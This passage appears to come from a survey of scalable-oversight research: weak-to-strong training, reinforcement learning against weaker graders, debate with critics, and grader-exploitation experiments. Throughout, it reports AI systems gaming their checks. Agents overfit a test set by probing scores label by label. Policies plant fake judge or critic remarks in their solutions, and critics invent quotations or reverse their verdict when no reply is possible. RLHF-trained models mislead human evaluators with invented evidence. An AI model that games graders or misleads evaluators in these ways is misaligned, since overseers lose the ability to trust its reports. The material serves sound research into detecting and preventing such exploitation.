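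Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used AI agents to search for better training methods. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including one that trains the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

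This is a large improvement over the roughly 10% of the gap that Burns and colleagues recovered on a very similar task. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others extracted correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks and recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

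Such tests gave mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor for code. A third method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, estimates which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting them might have helped.

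### From fixed labels to a reward

These experiments show that a model trained on a weak grader's labels can become more accurate than the grader. A developer could therefore use a weak grader to train a stronger one, provided that the stronger model already represents the task and cannot easily reproduce the weak grader's mistakes. The developer would still need some correct labels to check whether the new grader was more accurate than the weak one.

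They provide much less support for using the weak grader's verdicts directly as a reward. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) distinguishes approaches in which the weak model rewards the strong one from those that fine-tune the strong model on weak labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples before the student's training began, so the student's behaviour could not change which examples the supervisor saw. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the work that the grader sees.

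Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts at a difficult fix, and all of them fail. The grader correctly rejects 990 and accepts 10 that contain the locking error. These verdicts are 99% accurate, and a student trained on them as fixed labels might learn to recognise most bad fixes. Reinforcement learning on the same verdicts would instead train the agent to produce the locking error, because only those 10 attempts earn a reward, and the grader's rare mistake would become common.

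The experiments also used single inputs, such as a question or a pair of replies, rather than long agent logs in which the supervisor has to find the relevant evidence. Burns and colleagues tested their reward models only for accuracy and did not train a policy with them, so they left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would stay reliable if a policy were optimised against it.

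## Reinforcement learning against weaker and stronger graders

A grader's measured accuracy applies to the answers it was tested on, and training changes the policy's answers, so 94% accuracy on a test doesn't show that a grader is accurate enough to set a reward. Suppose that before training, 60% of a policy's answers are right, 39% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but convincing. The grader accepts 95% of the right answers, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones and all of the convincing wrong ones, so 94% of its verdicts are correct.

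In a simple model, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(k × r) and then rescales the shares so they add up to 1. Here r is the average reward for that kind of answer, and k is the amount of optimisation.

| k | Right answers | Average reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.94 | 93% |
| 50 | 83% | 0.96 | 79% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.99 | 27% |

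Early training removes the ordinary wrong answers, so the policy improves. After that, the reward can rise only if convincing wrong answers, which earn 1, replace right answers, which earn 0.95. Most of the grader's verdicts are then incorrect, even though the grader has not changed, and the rising reward does not reveal this. The grader's accuracy falls more easily on problems the policy cannot solve, because a convincing wrong answer only has to earn more than an ordinary wrong one.

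Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a "gold-standard" model in place of human judges. They found that too much optimisation against an imitation of that model lowered the gold-standard score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which a higher score on the imitation means a lower true reward. In the table, this stage begins somewhere after k = 5.

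### People with a few minutes to decide

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then supplies the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a policy's wrong answers harder for people to detect. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer and argue about QuALITY questions, and another to write programs for the APPS coding benchmark. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

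The 35 evaluators of the story questions had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong outputs. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

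| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. With R = 1 in the earlier notation for honest reward, the partial credit for admitting failure would have had to exceed 0.41 to favour honesty before training with the first reward model, and 0.65 after it. A credit of 0.5 would therefore have been enough at the start, but would have favoured false claims by the end.

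The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending 558 seconds on average instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. On the stories, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more plausible invented evidence.

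When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward, the model solved more tasks and misled people much less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The evaluators the policy misled never gave it feedback, so what it had learned from the substitute reward carried over to real people.

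The evaluators had the whole passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. They were probably better readers than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and people without a time limit had produced the correct answers. This is therefore not a clear case of either missing evidence or missing ability. It shows that a policy can become better at misleading a grader that is more capable in general but has to judge quickly. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or ability, so the experiment cannot show how much more of either they would have needed.

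### A weaker model as grader, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with a model as the grader. Their Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a frozen Flash Lite grader read each problem and solution. In the debate condition, the same policy model also wrote critiques. The rewards for the solution and critique summed to 1, so if the solution received 0.75, the critique received 0.25. The researchers measured accuracy with an answer key, but used it in the reward only in one comparison run.

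Kenton and colleagues found that without the critic, the reward rose throughout training while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With the critic, the grader's verdicts matched the truth about as well late in training as early on, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the answer key set the reward. Debate thus closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the grader alone and training with the answer key.

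The absence of a later decline matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, and an ordinary run could easily continue past that point.

The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and the four did not all use the same settings. The paper's estimate of a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is too confident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, a problem noted in the appendix. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone may delay exploitation of the grader, so the critic may not account for all of the delay.

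### How the policy won over the grader

The baseline policy began adding remarks to its solutions, written as though they came from the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the grader's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one transcript, the problem is to count the orders in which a secretary could type letters after lunch. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and the secretary types from the top and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 arrives at once and that the secretary types it next. It then only had to count the possible sets of remaining letters among the first seven, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

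The secretary could also have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 could arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704. The policy's solution left out these cases, but it included a remark that the critic "can't find flaws" and several assurances that the reasoning was easy to follow.

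The grader accepted the solution and rated its reasoning as sound, even though it had misread the policy's typing order, placing letter 9 last where the policy had placed it first. The grader had the problem and the proposed answer, which are enough to determine the verdict. It repeated the policy's argument without checking the main assumption.

Such persuasion may also spread easily from one problem to another. The policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones when its reward came from the answer key, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the grader, because whatever persuaded the grader on one problem often persuaded it on others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a grader's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to exploit the grader on a few problems could affect the policy's behaviour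 on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues had the grader choose the better of two solutions, hoping that seeing a correct one would help it spot a wrong one, but the policy exploited the grader faster. They also made the policy divide its solutions into short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner, perhaps because the format interfered with the reasoning.

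### Weakening the grader further

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the same grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its evidence stayed the same, so this is one of the cleaner tests of ability. Without a critic, the policy exploited the weakened grader faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and an extra round in which the solver could answer the critique slowed it further. With that extra round, the policy's accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the standard grader.

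The extra round had made no difference with the standard grader, which was already performing well. Elasky and colleagues reported a different pattern for models without debate training, where debate helped only graders above a capability threshold. The weakened Flash Lite grader may still have been above that threshold, or training may have made the debaters more useful to it.

In debates judged by the weakened grader, the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and both sides used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. The critic still helped on average, perhaps because some of its criticisms were valid and the solver could expect less reward for weak solutions when the critic might reply.

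### Keeping the critic from winning by default

A critic can exploit the grader too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the grader favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They believe debate training will lead debaters to exploit the grader unless something restricts them. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to a grader that cannot find it.

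Instructions to be honest did not keep the critic honest throughout training. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and warned against misleading the grader. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, since it earned nothing when the grader accepted a solution. The reward could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as one with the usual prompt.

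To find out whether the critic lacked knowledge, Kenton and colleagues trained it on solutions from a fixed model, using the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for bringing the grader to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognise many wrong solutions but had trouble conveying that knowledge to the grader. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the grader's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

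None of these runs had full information parity, because neither the grader nor the critic could read the reasoning the policy produced before writing its solution. Hiding this reasoning may keep it useful for monitoring, as discussed earlier, but it could have contained doubts or failed attempts that would have helped the grader. Like a reference solution, it could have helped even a grader unable to solve the problem.

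### Critics that did exploit the grader

A smaller experiment, posted on an online forum in 2026, had a different result. Qwen3-30B-A3B models proposed and criticised solutions to school competition problems, and a Llama 3.1 8B model graded the solutions. The policy's accuracy rose, and ended between the accuracy reached without a critic and the accuracy reached with an answer-key reward. But in the four-turn version, the grader became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

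The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution, even correct ones. In the four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution was correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The policy improved even as its grader got worse. This is possible because reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so a grader that accepts 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones still gives right answers a higher average reward. In the earlier notation, t had fallen but remained above f. A policy can learn mathematics with such a grader, but it is hard to reward honest reports, because the partial credit for admitting failure would have to lie between 0.01 and 0.10.

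Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these easier problems, and suggest that this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment left more room for improvement in both solving and criticising. The length of the critiques may also matter. A 768-token critique can be several times longer than 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues had seen their own critic dominate when its critiques had no length limit. The two experiments may therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

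In another version of the forum experiment, the grader was the same model as the debaters. This grader judged almost perfectly at the start, but critics learned to exploit it too, though more slowly. Equal capability did not prevent exploitation here, but each setting was run only once.

It is not yet clear whether the critic has to train alongside the policy. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not train was no better than using none. They also cite a study that imitated training by selecting the best of many samples. In that study, critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

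### Does the gap or the grader set the pace?

Some graders may fail sooner than others either because the policy exploiting them is more capable relative to them or because of their own weaknesses. The difference matters to a developer about to train a stronger model. If the capability gap is decisive, every new policy needs a better grader. Otherwise, a good enough grader could serve for several generations of models.

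Wang designed an experiment to compare these accounts, using 12 policy-grader pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The grader read the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and gave a single "Yes" or "No" on whether the final answer was correct. The policies had no private reasoning, so the grader saw essentially everything they wrote. This put policy and grader close to information parity, though they still differed in ability.

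The table shows the seven graders that trained the smaller policy, which could solve 33% of new problems at the start. The false positive rates use a threshold at which each grader initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Grader | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
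| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Better graders harmed accuracy less, but none of them clearly improved it. When Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so its lack of progress under the graders was due to their rewards. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under Qwen2.5-7B is little evidence about that grader. But its accuracy stayed at 32% with the answer key, so the drops to 2% and 9% did result from bad rewards.

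### A wrong sum that a larger grader accepted

The wrong sum mentioned earlier comes from step 57 of a run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the Qwen2.5-7B grader. After correctly working out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the policy wrote

5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

The sum is 41. The grader scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. The grader had almost five times as many parameters as the policy and could see the whole calculation.

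Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the graders had accepted but the automatic scoring had marked wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was in the plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In another 54 it was a false calculation, and in 28 a misread quantity. The answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, not strings of odd symbols designed to confuse a model. False calculations were no more common under the weaker Qwen graders than under the strongest one.

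The grader had to give its verdict in one word, so it could not redo the sum in writing. Letting it write a few lines of working might have helped, but in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit Flash Lite even though Flash Lite could write thousands of words.

### Two comparisons that went against the gap account

To compare how far different graders had deteriorated, Wang calculated the fooled fraction,

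(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the false positive rate before training and f is the current one. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the grader accepts every wrong answer. For example, Qwen2.5-3B started by accepting 26.5% of the small policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

The capability gap was logit(AUC of the grader) − logit(accuracy of the policy), where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]. A larger gap means a larger lead for the grader over the policy. Before most of the runs, Wang chose two pairs of settings, and in each the weaker grader had the larger lead.

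| Policy and grader | Grader's lead | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5-3B grader | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5-7B grader | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B grader | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5-3B grader | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The first two rows form one comparison and the last two form the other. In both, the grader with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely. If the size of the gap determined how quickly a grader failed, that grader should have lasted at least as long as the other.

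Across all 12 settings, the final fooled fraction tended to fall as the grader's AUC rose (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and the interval included zero. This favours the grader account, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. Neither the grader's AUC nor the capability gap was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation. Because the settings share policies and graders, these intervals understate the uncertainty.

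Only one grader was smaller than its policy, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters that graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It failed almost completely, with a fooled fraction of 0.98, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had already reached 0.97 when grading the same policy, so there was almost no room for a worse result. The smaller grader did not fail sooner. It also solved about as many problems as the policy and came from another model family. The experiment therefore hardly tests the case that worries developers most, a policy much more capable than its grader.

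Wang's study covers one task, with two to four runs for most settings, and the largest grader had 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. In a check of 300 answers that the scoring had marked wrong, 17 were right, most of them in one setting. Correcting for this slightly strengthened the main comparison.

### Medical and scientific answers

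In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in open-ended questions about medicine and science, which, unlike math problems, have no answer key. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by grading the policy's responses against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test questions.

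On the medical questions, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Both graders assessed the same responses, so missing evidence does not explain the divergence. The stronger grader is imperfect, but a constant bias would not make its score rise and then fall.

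Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the policy could no longer get the same reward every time from one shortcut, such as a tidy summary at the start of every answer. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger grader's average score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine. The grader was no more capable and had no new information, so a developer can slow exploitation somewhat without improving either kind of parity.

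They also trained smaller policies with the same grader. On medicine, the drop from the peak score to the late average was 3.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy, 4.7 for the 4-billion policy and 3.5 for the 1.7-billion policy. On science, the drops were 17.1, 21.6 and 15.9 points, in the same order. The largest policy did not have the largest drop in either domain, which suggests that a more capable policy does not always exploit a fixed grader more severely. But the smaller policies started from lower scores, so drops of the same size may not be equally damaging.

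### Weighing the two accounts

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their grader, the policy exploited it faster. This result fits the gap account and the grader account equally well, because weakening the grader both lowered its quality and widened the gap. Any experiment that changes only the grader will fail to distinguish the two accounts for the same reason, so it is more informative to change the policy and keep the grader fixed.

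In Wang's results for four graders, tripling the policy's size did not make exploitation worse. Under Qwen2.5-3B, the larger policy reached a lower fooled fraction than the smaller one, 0.65 compared with 0.82. Under Qwen2.5-7B, the two policies' fooled fractions were equal after correction for misread answers, and under the other two graders they were close. The results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, as is an earlier finding, which Wang cites, that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised to about the same degree.

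These results make it unlikely, at least over the range tested, that the capability gap between policy and grader alone determines how soon the policy exploits the grader. A small policy can find and exploit weaknesses in a large grader with a clear lead within 100 steps, and a better grader can go longer without being exploited even if its lead is narrower.

They do not show that a grader's quality is independent of the policy. Qwen2.5-3B had an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger policy's, and a grader that Zhou and colleagues tested did much worse on a strong model's wrong solutions than on a weak one's. A more capable policy may reduce the quality of its grader simply by making mistakes that are harder to detect. In that case, the two accounts predict the same outcome.

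Wang also acknowledges that results from two small policies cannot rule out a sudden change in more capable ones. A policy that cannot construct a subtle false proof cannot earn a reward for one, even if the grader would easily accept it. Similarly, a weak coding agent might never make the locking error in the payment example, because it might never write a fix that fails only within that narrow interval.

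A more decisive experiment would train several policies, some weaker than the grader and some much stronger, on problems chosen so that the grader's initial AUC was the same for each policy. If the stronger policies still exploited the grader faster, the capability gap would matter independently of initial AUC. Until then, the grader's measured false positive rate on the current policy's answers is a better guide for developers than the two models' relative sizes or solve rates.

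### Optimising against a grader and learning from its labels

Burns and colleagues showed that a strong model can outperform the weak supervisor whose labels it learns from. This is consistent with the declines described here, because their student learned from labels fixed in advance. The student could copy the supervisor's mistakes but, unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, could not find new outputs that the supervisor would misgrade.

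Fixed labels are not completely safe either. Some methods train a policy directly on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that such policies also improve and then get worse. They used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality, and a formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the results well:

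R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the data and the model. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to its starting level at d ≈ 7.4.

This training uses no grader, so the policy cannot exploit one by trial and error. A likely reason for the decline is that the data provide no information about responses unlike those they contain. If people preferred the longer reply in most pairs, the policy can learn to write replies longer than any in the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that a more capable policy may sometimes make fewer errors of this kind.

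The two kinds of training therefore differ in degree. In both, the policy can move beyond the cases where the labels or verdicts were reliable, but reinforcement learning also rewards it for finding the grader's mistakes. A developer could collect new labels as the policy changes and use them to update the grader. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better than such updating as models become more capable, because the critic improves along with the policy.
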